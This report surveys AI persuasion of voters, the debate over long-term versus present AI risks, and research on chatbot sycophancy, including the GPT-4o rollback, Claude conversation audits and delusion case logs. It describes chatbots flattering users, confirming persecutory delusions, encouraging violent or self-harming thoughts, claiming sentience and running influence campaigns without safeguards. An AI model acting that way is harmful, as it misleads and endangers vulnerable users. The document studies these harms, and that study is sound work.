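Campaigns cannot edit a chatbot's instructions, but they can try to change the material it finds online, a practice known as answer-engine optimization. Run For Something, a progressive group, built a tool called CampSight to find out what ChatGPT was telling people about some 400 candidates the group had endorsed, according to WTOP's *How AI is starting to influence political campaigns* (2026). Strategists have also begun to publish more material in formats they think chatbots are more likely to use, such as bullet points, The Philadelphia Inquirer reports.

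It is not clear how well this works. Experts do not know how best to shape chatbots' answers, and many campaigns have no staff to spare for it, according to NOTUS. AI companies say they train their models to resist manipulation. Some candidates may benefit without trying. Velez told the Inquirer that chatbots can more easily find the views of candidates who often appear in the local press and on social media.

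In July 2024 the ratings company NewsGuard found that ten leading chatbots repeated false stories linked to a Russian influence operation in about 32% of its tests, according to Lawfare. Some of the stories came from websites posing as American local newspapers, such as the "Boston Times". The models NewsGuard tested are now more than two years old, so today's chatbots may do better or worse.

Someone who can put pressure on a chatbot company may be able to change far more answers than a planted story or a well-formatted web page, which affects only the answers that draw on it. In 2025 Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, wrote to several AI companies after their chatbots had ranked Donald Trump low on antisemitism, and gave them until 23 July to explain themselves, according to The Forward. In Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump*, two legal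 experts said the companies had a strong legal position, citing a 2024 case about a New York regulator who had pressed insurers to stop serving the National Rifle Association. A company might still soften a few answers to avoid a dispute with a government.

### Persuasive power and reach

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, argues that being persuasive is easier than getting someone's attention or changing an opinion they already hold. He cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues that, including the cost of reaching people, a chatbot campaign would cost $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods. With $1 million, a campaign could therefore persuade about 13,000 to 21,000 people instead of 10,000. This advantage would be useful but much smaller than the near-zero cost of generating text might suggest.

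The UBI experiment supports Simon on both points, since 40% of the hidden-persuasion group never encountered the argument and the rest barely changed their minds. But his point about attention applies less to a company that runs a popular assistant, because its users come to it every day. Such a company would mainly have to steer conversations to the right subject without annoying users.

Automation could also make it cheaper for others to reach people. In spring 2026, Anthropic tested whether its models could plan and run influence campaigns, such as ones using fake personas, without human prompting. Its latest models refused nearly every task when safeguards were in place. Without safeguards, two models completed more than half of the tasks, although Anthropic judged that they would still need substantial human direction in practice. Fake accounts would also have to compete for attention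 with everything else online.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, reasons that if every campaign and intelligence agency can now use software that argues better than the best human debaters, its effects should be visible somewhere, and he finds no evidence of them. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, also thinks that chatbots are probably not yet more persuasive than professionals in the real world, but warns that people understand AI's persuasive abilities much less well than its abilities in mathematics or cybersecurity.

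The lack of visible results is good evidence against very large effects. If chatbots had shifted millions of voters by 20 points, pollsters would probably have noticed. The lack of visible results is much weaker evidence against an effect of 1 point, the estimate for hidden persuasion on universal basic income, because polls routinely miss by more than that and nobody knows how the same election would have gone without chatbots. As Velez and colleagues acknowledge, an effect of that size could still matter in a close election.

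## Chatbots that flatter: experiments, conversation records and case reports

A chatbot can change what people think by agreeing with them, even if nobody has instructed it to persuade them. A sycophantic chatbot pushes each user further in the direction they already lean, whereas a political chatbot pushes all its users towards the same side. If the sycophantic chatbot's leftward and rightward shifts cancel out, the average opinion stays the same, so polls and election results may not reveal the effect.

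### Why training on approval can produce flattery

Developers improve a language model's replies by scoring them and making high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether the reply is correct, safe and liked by users. People often like to hear that they are right, so agreeing with them tends to raise the score.

Suppose a user asks about leaving her job to sell an untested invention. The table gives invented scores for two possible replies.

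| Reply | Quality | User approval | Total if approval counts for 20% | Total if approval counts for 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | 0.8 | 0.4 | **0.72** | 0.64 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.66 | **0.72** |

With the higher weight on approval, training favours the flattering reply, although nobody set out to build a flatterer.

Something similar seems to have happened at OpenAI in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. OpenAI changed several things at once, so its account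 does not show how much the ratings contributed.

OpenAI's automated tests had looked good, and users in a small trial had liked the new version. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. Within days it began restoring the earlier version. The trial was unlikely to catch the problem because it relied partly on the same kind of user approval that had helped to cause it. A thumbs-up, like a click on a feed, records an immediate reaction rather than a considered judgement. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

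### How often chatbots take the user's side

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 leading models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The models sided with the poster 51% of the time on average, although the forum had decided in every case that the poster was in the wrong. Because the researchers chose only such posts, this figure is not the models' error rate on ordinary disputes.

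Newer models also tend to take the user's side. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, sent standard questions about 30 decisions to 102 models, including those behind the leading consumer chatbots as of September 2026. Every model gave more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it, and this tendency has shown no clear trend since 2024. Anthropic reports that sycophancy has declined across generations of its models. The findings may differ because they cover different models and behaviours.

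### Conflicts and apologies

Cheng and colleagues asked 800 Americans to recall a real conflict and discuss it with a chatbot. They randomly assigned people to a sycophantic chatbot that endorsed their actions or to one that disapproved of those actions. On seven-point scales, people who talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right and 0.49 points less willing to make amends, for example by apologizing, than people who talked to the disapproving one.

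The effects were larger in two experiments in which 1,605 people imagined being in a conflict and read a single reply. When participants then wrote to the other person, 50% of those who had read a sycophantic reply apologized or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others. Sycophantic replies mentioned the other person's perspective less often, which may explain part of the difference. People trusted a reply less if they thought it came from an AI rather than a human, but the reply affected their judgement just as much.

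These experiments had no neutral chatbot and no group without advice, so the sycophantic chatbot may have discouraged people from making amends, the disapproving one may have encouraged them, or both. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 1,099 people that included a neutral chatbot. After one conversation, the sycophantic chatbot had not made people blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than the neutral one had. This suggests that the disapproving chatbot may account for some of the difference Cheng and colleagues found, although the two studies measured different outcomes.

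### Confidence without discovery

A chatbot can also mislead people with true information if it selects only what fits their beliefs. Batista and Griffiths (2026) studied this in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, using a game in which people try to discover a hidden rule about sets of three numbers. The first example was 2-4-6, and the rule was that all three numbers were even.

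Suppose a player thinks that "even numbers rising by two" and "any even numbers" are equally likely to be the rule, and the chatbot offers 8-10-12. If she thinks this example is ten times as likely under the first rule, she should be 10/11, or 91%, sure of the first rule. After another such example, she should be 99% sure. Her reasoning would be sound if the examples were a random sample of sets that fit the true rule. But if the chatbot chose them to match her guess, it would have shown them under either rule, so they aren't evidence for either one.

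Batista and Griffiths prove that, in their model, such examples make individuals more certain but leave the share of people who favour each rule unchanged on average. They tested the idea on 557 people, who each saw two more examples after 2-4-6.

| How the chatbot chose examples | Found the rule | Average change in confidence (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| At random from even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
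| To contradict the player's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To confirm the player's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instruction on how to choose | 5.9% | +5.4 |

Confirming examples clearly made people more confident than contradicting ones did. Fewer people who saw confirming examples found the rule (8.4% versus 14.1%), but that difference was not statistically significant. People who used the ordinary chatbot, which had no instruction on how to choose examples, did significantly worse than people given random examples. The ordinary chatbot's effects resembled those of deliberate confirmation.

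With a fifth version, which praised players enthusiastically but had no instruction on how to choose examples, 11.8% found the rule. Selective evidence may therefore matter more than praise. The game was short and abstract, and players had little reason to care about the answer. Also, 16.1% of players given random examples left before giving a final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% of those given confirming examples. This difference could have distorted the comparison.

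### Decisions with and without a chatbot

People may still make better decisions with a flattering chatbot than on their own. In March 2026, Conlon and Schwardmann gave about 1,500 Americans ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how much to invest in shares, how much money to give a stranger or how much tax someone owes. Participants first said which way they were leaning. For each decision, they were then randomly assigned to answer alone, talk to an ordinary chatbot for about three minutes, or talk to one instructed to make them feel confident in their leaning.

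Without a chatbot, the choices of people who leaned in opposite directions were about 1.03 standard deviations apart. On average, 62% of the ordinary chatbot's arguments favoured the user's side, but it still narrowed this gap by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth. Of 249 researchers who made predictions about the result, 82% had expected the gap to widen. With the more sycophantic chatbot, 77% of the arguments favoured the user's side, and most of the narrowing disappeared, leaving the gap about the same as with no chatbot.

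Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users expect chatbots to be agreeable and discount their replies, much as an employer discounts the praise in a reference. Users who do this can still learn from the facts and objections in those replies. On questions with a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations. However, *Technological folie à deux*, a paper on chatbots and mental health, argues that users typically underestimate sycophancy. If so, they discount the replies too little.

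A narrower gap between what people give is not always an improvement. If two people give different amounts to a stranger because they have different values, a chatbot that moves both towards the middle may lead each of them away from those values.

These results are compatible with those of Cheng and colleagues. In both studies, more sycophantic advice kept people closer to their own side than less sycophantic advice did. Only Conlon and Schwardmann compared the chatbots with no advice, and they found that the ordinary chatbot still moved people away from their initial leaning. But people may be more open to objections about a tax calculation than about a quarrel with their sister.

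Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, found that sycophancy had little effect on opinions. They had 200 people discuss three policies, such as a four-day working week, with one of four versions of the same model. One was instructed to put accuracy first, one had no special instructions, one was mildly sycophantic and one was strongly sycophantic. On average, confidence rose by 0.38 points on a five-point scale, and people changed their opinion ratings in about 37% of discussions. Neither result differed significantly between versions.

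Confidence fell in 13.9% of discussions with the accuracy-first version, compared with 3.6% for the ordinary one. The evidence for this difference weakens after correcting for the number of outcomes tested. Confidence also fell more often with the strongly sycophantic version (9.7%) than with the ordinary one, so confidence did not simply rise with the amount of flattery. With only about 50 people per version, the study could easily have missed moderate effects.

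### What users prefer

Naveed and Fain also tested how often each version stuck to the correct answer when a simulated user repeatedly pressed it to accept a wrong one. The accuracy-first version ended with 81.9% correct answers, the ordinary one with 59.6% and the strongly sycophantic one with 8.7%. Yet people who discussed policies with the accuracy-first version found it less respectful and less satisfying than other participants found any of the other three. They may have disliked its tone more than its disagreement, since the instructions affected both.

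When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. These people tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice.

However, people do not seem to want unlimited flattery. Participants in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment found the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, and Naveed and Fain found that making the ordinary version more sycophantic did not significantly raise its ratings. A company might therefore lose approval by making its chatbot franker but gain little by making it flatter users more.

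### Close relationships

Ibrahim and colleagues conducted five studies, including the one on users' choices, with 3,075 participants. In the longest, 1,364 Americans either discussed personal problems with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, in 12 sessions over three weeks, or had no chatbot. By the end, people with the sycophantic chatbot were nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask close friends and family.

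They also rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for people with the neutral chatbot, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations. They did not spend less time with others or feel less understood by them. Ibrahim and colleagues think ordinary conversation seems worse when compared with a chatbot that is effortlessly understanding. In another of the studies, with 592 people, a single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot made people expect that a friend, partner or relative would take slightly more effort to understand them (0.18 standard deviations).

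The result for social satisfaction needs replication, because it was not one of the study's main outcomes. The researchers also chose topics where agreement might be harmful, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so the effect may be smaller in everyday use. It could also grow over years of use, or people could get used to the chatbot and stop making the comparison.

### What 1.5 million conversations with Claude contained

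Experiments cannot show how often harmful conversations occur in ordinary use. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for them in about 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025.

One Claude model first filtered out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. A more capable model then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on three kinds of potential distortion. The table shows what counted as severe and how common it was.

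| What the conversation could distort | Example of a severe case | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | The chatbot confirms a delusion or invents information | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | The user systematically leaves moral judgements to the chatbot | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | The user hands over many decisions and actions in different areas of life | 1 in 6,000 |

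Mild cases were much more common, at between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 for each kind. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but under 1% of those about software. In some of the severe cases, Claude used words such as "CONFIRMED" to endorse users' beliefs that relatives or government agencies were persecuting them. In others, it wrote romantic messages that users appeared to send unchanged.

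When the researchers compared the model's ratings with human ones, over 95% were within one level. That is a loose test on a four-level scale, since a model that rated every moderate case severe would pass. Severe cases are so rare that small errors matter. If the model wrongly gave the severe label for beliefs to 1 in every 2,000 conversations, those mistakes would account for about two-thirds of the 1 in 1,300 conversations that received it.

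These figures measure potential distortion because the researchers could see a conversation but not the person's values or what happened next. Someone who asks Claude to write a message ending a relationship may have thought about it for months and mean every word, or may send it and regret it. The researchers found signs of actual distortion of beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, such as a user acting on a conspiracy theory that Claude had endorsed. They found signs of distorted actions in 0.018%, such as a user regretting a message Claude had written. They think these figures are probably underestimates, because people who regret following Claude's advice may never return to say so. But some users may have held the false beliefs before they talked to Claude.

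Among rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than usual. According to Anthropic, the share fell below the usual level when users seemed to have acted against their values, but stayed high when they had acted on false beliefs, presumably because they still held those beliefs. People who leave ratings may not be typical, but the pattern is a reason for developers to be careful about training on ratings.

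In the rated conversations, moderate and severe potential also became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Anthropic does not know why. Claude's behaviour, its users or the kinds of conversation people chose to rate may have changed.

### Delusions, dependence and suicide

The most serious harms appear in case reports. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported, or whose relatives reported, that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. One user believed that the chatbot was sentient and that he or she had to kill OpenAI employees. This user died by suicide while messaging the chatbot. Others believed they had made great discoveries in physics, or began writing as if they were prophets.

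More than 80% of the chatbots' messages in these logs showed signs of sycophancy, and about a fifth misrepresented the chatbot as sentient. When users disclosed violent thoughts, the chatbots encouraged those thoughts in a third of cases. When users disclosed suicidal thoughts, the chatbots usually acknowledged their feelings but in a few cases encouraged self-harm. Conversations tended to last much longer after either side expressed romantic interest. Romantic messages may have kept people talking, or people already attached to the chatbot may have been more likely to exchange them.

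Clinicians have reported other cases. Moore and colleagues cite a review of psychiatric notes that found 38 patients whose chatbot use may have harmed their mental health. *When the market asks no price* cites Sakata's report of 12 hospitalizations in one year for psychotic episodes associated with chatbots.

In lawsuits, plaintiffs have also blamed chatbots for suicides, including those of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who used Character.AI, and Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who used ChatGPT. In November 2025, two legal organizations filed seven more suits against OpenAI, alleging dependency, delusions and suicide. These complaints give only the plaintiffs' account.

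These cases can't be used to estimate a rate, because nobody knows how many similar cases went unreported or how many users the reported ones came from. Moore and colleagues recruited many participants through a support group and kept only logs with evidence of delusions, so the fact that all 19 people in the study had delusions doesn't show how common delusions are among users.

Chatbots have so many users that some will develop psychosis by coincidence. Suppose 100 million people use a chatbot and 2 in every 10,000 of them would develop psychosis in a given year without it. That is 20,000 people, many of whom might discuss their delusions with the chatbot. If the chatbot caused another 2,000 cases, doctors could not tell from an individual patient's history whether the chatbot had caused the illness.

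Heavy chatbot use before a psychotic episode may also be an early symptom rather than a cause, since a person developing psychosis may sleep badly, withdraw from friends and spend whole nights talking to a chatbot. People had delusions about technology long before chatbots existed. A 1919 paper described patients who believed that an "influencing machine" was controlling them. A chatbot could still make an existing illness worse, and a reply that encourages violence is dangerous whatever caused the user's delusion.

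Evidence of dependence is also hard to interpret. Anthropic found severe attachment to Claude in about 1 in 1,200 conversations and severe dependence in about 1 in 2,500. Because one dependent person may have hundreds of conversations, these rates don't show how many people are affected. Lonely or distressed people may also rely on a chatbot because they have nobody else to talk to. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review of research on companion chatbots, counts emotional reliance among some heavy users as an observed risk, but treats harms inferred from companies' commercial incentives as untested hypotheses.

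Chatbots can also help people with mental illness. Moore and colleagues cite a randomized trial in which adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders who used a therapy chatbot improved more than those on a waiting list. That result may not apply to general-purpose chatbots, which companies did not design as treatment. To estimate how often those chatbots cause or worsen delusions, researchers would have to follow a large group of users from before anyone became ill and record their earlier symptoms. They would also have to compare these users with similar people who used chatbots less or had a less sycophantic version.

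## Does attention to long-term AI risk draw effort away from these harms?

Some researchers and company executives warn that future AI systems could escape human control. They call this an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or irreversible decline. Critics reply that such warnings draw attention, money and political effort away from harms AI already causes. This distraction claim became prominent in 2023. People on both sides have often asserted their view without evidence, although researchers can test much of it.

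### The claim in its proponents' words

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organization that campaigns on catastrophic risks, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. More than 2,000 people signed, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk. Three days later, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023), in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, called it "dangerous to distract ourselves with a fantasized AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse". (*Stochastic Parrots* was their 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models.)

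They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as marking synthetic media, but argued that it ignored harms companies were already causing, including the exploitation of workers, mass data theft and the concentration of power. They also objected to the phrase "powerful digital minds". They thought this language exaggerated what the systems can do, led people to trust them too readily, and shifted responsibility from companies to their products. They wanted laws that would make companies disclose their training data and take responsibility for what their systems produce.

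Meredith Whittaker, president of the Signal Foundation, made a similar argument after the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton left Google to warn that AI might destroy humanity. In Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI's biggest risk isn't 'consciousness'*, she said the fear of conscious machines was "distracting us from what's real on the ground", particularly a few corporations' control of the technology. Hinton had said on CNN that Gebru's concerns were less "existentially serious" than his own. Whittaker objected that present harms can be existential for people with less money and power than Hinton.

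That June, an editorial in *Nature* argued that the image of AI as an all-powerful machine helps technology companies because it "encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulating the industry" (quoted in Price, 2024, *Big bang, low bar*). According to Techdirt, Arvind Narayanan considered the long-term concerns valid but said people had "strategically deployed" them to divert attention from present harms. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch makes a milder claim in *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025). It takes long-term risks seriously but objects when superintelligence gets "outsized attention" while existing models already need governing.

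### Separating the parts of the claim

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) ask whether each supposed effect of talk about existential risk exists, whether the talk caused it, and whether it draws attention away from present harms. They conclude that the distraction claim is largely unsupported but accept that some distraction could occur. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, so he has a stake in the answer.

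The claim makes at least five different predictions.

| Part of the claim | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Public concern | People who hear about extinction worry less about present harms |
| News coverage | Stories about extinction replace stories about present harms |
| Research money and talent | Funders and researchers move from present harms to future ones |
| Lawmakers' time | Legislatures pass fewer or weaker laws on present harms |
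| Cover for companies | Companies use talk of extinction to avoid rules on current products |

Each prediction is about how things differ from a world in which nobody talked about extinction. Suppose funding for research on present harms rises from $100 million to $120 million while talk of extinction also grows. That talk has drawn money away if funding would otherwise have reached $140 million, and has helped if funding would otherwise have stayed at $100 million. The trend is the same in both cases, so it cannot show which is true. Most of the evidence on everything except public concern consists of trends.

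### Public concern

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines and opening passages about AI as a threat to human survival. Others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* to keep the style the same across groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, or how large their impact would be.

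The existential-risk headlines raised ratings of how capable AI is of causing a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The table shows the same headlines' effect on ratings of present harms. Only the figure in bold remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

| Rating of present harms | February 2024 | May 2024 | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
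| AI's capability of causing them (1 to 5) | **+0.18** | – | +0.12 |
| AI's capability of causing them (1 to 10) | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact if they occur (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The fall of 0.42 in May fits the distraction claim and narrowly missed significance after correction. But the larger June experiment found no fall. Its margin of error was roughly 0.3 points either way, so a fall of 0.4 is implausible but one of 0.1 is still possible. Half of the May participants were British and all the June participants were American, so a difference between the countries may also help explain the results.

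One explanation for the overall result is that worries about the same technology usually reinforce each other. People who learn a new reason to fear AI seldom conclude that its other dangers are smaller. The February result fits this explanation, although the evidence for it was weaker in June.

The experiments don't settle what happens to money or laws, because participants could rate both risks higher without giving anything up. A foundation that gives an extra $1 million to research on AI takeover has $1 million less for everything else, even if its staff have also become more worried about bias. Participants also read only a few short texts, whereas officials or donors may hear the same argument for years. Hoes described the finding cautiously in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks does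 not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

In October 2025, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues showed 1,063 Americans sets of four messages about AI and asked them to pick the most and least compelling message in each set (*From Catastrophic to Concrete*, 2025). Each person judged 15 sets, drawn from 18 messages on six themes. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst.

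If warnings of extinction motivate so few people, they are unlikely to be drawing many away from campaigns about present harms. The test cannot show this directly, because it compared the appeal of messages without measuring whether one message reduced support for another cause. Trippenbach and colleagues also report that searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until news in August 2025 of suicides linked to chatbots.

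The researchers want stronger policies against catastrophic risks and propose to build support for those policies by talking about jobs, children and relationships. Concern about extinction thus gives some campaigners a reason to publicize present harms. Critics could fairly ask whether those campaigners would continue once they had the policies they wanted.

Defenders of the distraction claim can also draw on this study. Trippenbach and colleagues note that elites and institutions mostly determine policy when the public pays little attention to an issue. Distraction among a few hundred officials and advisers could therefore greatly affect policy without showing up in public surveys.

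### News coverage

When an editor has room for only one AI story, a dramatic warning probably displaces another story that day. Over a longer period, the warning may also create demand for other stories about AI. For example, Whittaker was interviewed about corporate power because Hinton's resignation was in the news.

Swoboda and colleagues cite a 2023 review of indirect indicators, which found that Google searches for researchers and organizations concerned with present harms mostly held steady or rose after the warnings of spring 2023. Several of these researchers also gained Twitter followers faster than before. In the review's model of searches from January 2022 onwards, a rise of one standard deviation in searches about existential risk was associated with a rise of 0.3 in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, and a fall of 0.3 in searches about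 copyright. Most of the other relationships were indistinguishable from zero.

These figures are weak evidence against distraction. ChatGPT made people curious about AI, which could have raised both kinds of search, and the model could not account for every such cause. Searches also reflect readers' interests, which may differ from what newspapers print. A more direct test would count stories about present harms before and after the warnings, and compare outlets that covered the warnings heavily with outlets that did not.

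### Research money and talent

According to *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023), people who work on present harms complain that those focused on long-term risk have been better at recruiting students, placing sympathizers in influential posts and shaping how governments respond. Some people who focus on long-term risk dispute that there is any imbalance.

The grants in the 2023 review show no sudden collapse in funding for work on present harms. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years in 2021, then $1.33 million over three years in August 2023. Ford also gave Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute $1 million over three years in 2021, then $1.1 million over two years in August 2023. That November, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on present harms, but did not give a timeframe. However, the review listed no renewal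 of a two-year, $1 million grant that the MacArthur Foundation had given Gebru's institute in 2021.

A few grants cannot represent a whole field, and these are now three years old. Foundations often plan months ahead, so the 2023 figures would also not show a slow change in priorities. But spending on research into either kind of risk is small compared with commercial investment. According to figures Swoboda and colleagues cite, funding for generative AI reached $25.2 billion in 2023, more than a hundred times the philanthropies' $200 million.

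Competition for people may be stronger. A doctoral student who studies how to control advanced AI cannot spend the same years studying how feeds affect teenagers. But her choice takes effort away from research on feeds only if she would otherwise have done that research, rather than worked on computer vision or in finance.

Some major studies of feeds and chatbots have come from organizations better known for work on advanced AI. Jonathan Stray, the lead author of the six-month feed experiment on Facebook, Reddit and X, works at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Stuart Russell founded. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) has co-authors from the centre, Meta and elsewhere. Coefficient Giving, a large funder of work on catastrophic AI risk, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, have also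 funded or hosted major studies of these harms.

Such examples disprove only the extreme claim that concern about long-term risk leaves no room for present harms. They do not show whether total effort rose or fell, because nobody knows how the same people and money would otherwise have been used. The examples may also reflect a narrow choice of topics. People who fear that a future AI could manipulate its overseers are interested in persuasion by chatbots, but the exploitation of workers, which Gebru and colleagues put at the top of their list, has no obvious connection to that fear.

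### Lawmakers' time

Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 is one of the better examples supporting the claim that attention to long-term risk draws effort away from present harms. Three of its four discussions of risks covered subjects related to existential risk, and the fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness. The organizers argued that other national and international processes were better suited to present harms. Swoboda and colleagues compare this with climate summits, which concentrate on global warming and leave air pollution to other forums. This defence holds only if the other forums actually deal with present harms.

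Domestic lawmaking fits the claim less well. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 dealt with bias, fraud, disinformation and job losses as well as the dangers of the most powerful models. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems but vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. He argued partly that the vetoed bill overlooked smaller, specialized models that might be just as harmful.

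Governments have also acted on social media while warnings about extinction from AI were prominent. Australia barred children under 16 from holding accounts, the European Commission opened proceedings against TikTok and Meta, and 47 American states reached a settlement with Meta. Many of the officials involved enforce consumer protection or online safety law and have little to do with catastrophic AI risk, so the two subjects probably did not compete much for their time. Chatbots that flatter or persuade are more likely to compete with catastrophic risks for attention, because one committee may have to deal with both in the same bill, and a hearing on one leaves less time for the other.

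A bill that addresses both long-term risks and present harms can also win support from people concerned with either. Narayanan said in 2025 that he had been wrong about the distraction argument, as a claim about both individual opinions and the groups that influence policy. He pointed to Biden's order as an early case in which people concerned with safety and people concerned with ethics benefited from each other's efforts, even though they were generally unwilling to work together. His view carries some weight because he had publicly argued the opposite, but it is a judgement about a handful of cases. Defenders of the distraction argument can reply that laws on present harms might have been stronger if lawmakers had heard less about extinction.

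### Cover for companies

A company could benefit from talk of extinction even if everyone remained just as worried about present harms. Such talk might make its products seem powerful, make it look responsible, or steer lawmakers towards rules for systems that do not yet exist. AI Now Institute's *AI Isn't Omnipotent. It's Janky*, which introduces an interview with the institute's executive director, Amba Kak, argues that futuristic risks distract from what really scares companies, which is regulation today. *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks* (Sætra and Danaher, 2023) reports a stronger accusation by the computer scientist Joanna Bryson. She called a 2023 statement on extinction, whose signatories included the heads of leading AI companies, "openly regulatory interference" and suggested that its real purpose was to slow or misdirect the EU's AI Act.

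Swoboda and colleagues reply that tobacco and energy companies have typically played down the dangers of their products, and that a company describing its own product as a threat to humanity invites regulation. They also think the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment boom than fear of extinction. These replies make a deliberate plot less plausible. But executives can sincerely believe a warning and still profit from it, and a company loses little by supporting a rule for future systems if doing so delays a rule for current ones. Researchers could check whether this happens by comparing what companies say about extinction with how they lobby on laws that affect existing products.

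In the Los Angeles trial over feeds, Meta and Google relied on defences unrelated to future AI, such as arguing that the plaintiff's problems could have had other causes.

Companies can also benefit from the distraction claim. When Nick Clegg was Meta's president of global affairs, he argued that speculative predictions should not crowd out present challenges. Meta was then releasing the weights of its language models for download, a practice that strict rules on catastrophic risk might have limited. An argument that benefits a company may still be true, but the benefit is a good reason to check it.

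### The opposite complaint

Some people who fear extinction from AI think the focus on present harms takes attention from catastrophic risk. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers to warn of AI takeover, has complained that small current issues derailed efforts to prevent everyone's death. One concern is that if developers fix each visible fault, such as a biased answer, regulators may consider a model safe to release even though nobody has worked out how to control it. Another is that disputes over bias may have turned some American politicians against anything called "AI safety".

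Newsom's decisions fit this complaint better than the distraction claim, although he gave other reasons for his veto. Hoes and Gilardi's test of the distraction claim does not refute the complaint, because warnings of extinction might leave concern about bias unchanged even if years of debate about bias had reduced concern about extinction.

Price argues that nobody should set catastrophic risk aside because, in ordinary safety practice, the worse an accident would be, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. Airlines have about three serious accidents a year in more than 36 million flights, or roughly one per ten million flights. Price takes this rate as a crude upper limit on the acceptable chance of an AI disaster that threatens the human species. Hoes and Gilardi cite a survey in which the median machine-learning researcher put the chance of an outcome such as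 extinction at 5%. Even if that estimate were 10,000 times too high, the risk would be 1 in 200,000, or 50 times Price's limit.

Critics can object that 5% is a guess about something without precedent, and that this reasoning would let anyone demand attention by describing a large enough catastrophe. Price thinks the second objection is reasonable in general but does not apply when leading experts give probabilities that are far from tiny. His principle shows that the risk deserves serious attention, but it does not show that the effort should come from work on present harms, and Price wants people to address both.

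### Attempts to connect present and future risks

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh made an early attempt to reconcile the two camps in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019). They argued that present decisions shape later ones. For example, a law that lets outside researchers inspect a recommendation system could provide inspectors, legal powers and habits of disclosure that would later be useful for more dangerous systems. They also thought that people working on immediate problems could learn from the forecasting and planning of people working on long-term risks.

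Sætra and Danaher propose that both camps use the methods companies use to manage risk. Each risk would go in a table according to its likelihood and impact. For example, bias might be rated almost certain but limited in impact, and extinction unlikely but extreme. An organization can then tolerate a risk, reduce it, transfer it to someone else or stop the activity that causes it. They compare this with a chemical company that has to prevent spills this year while preparing for a future in which its whole business may no longer be viable.

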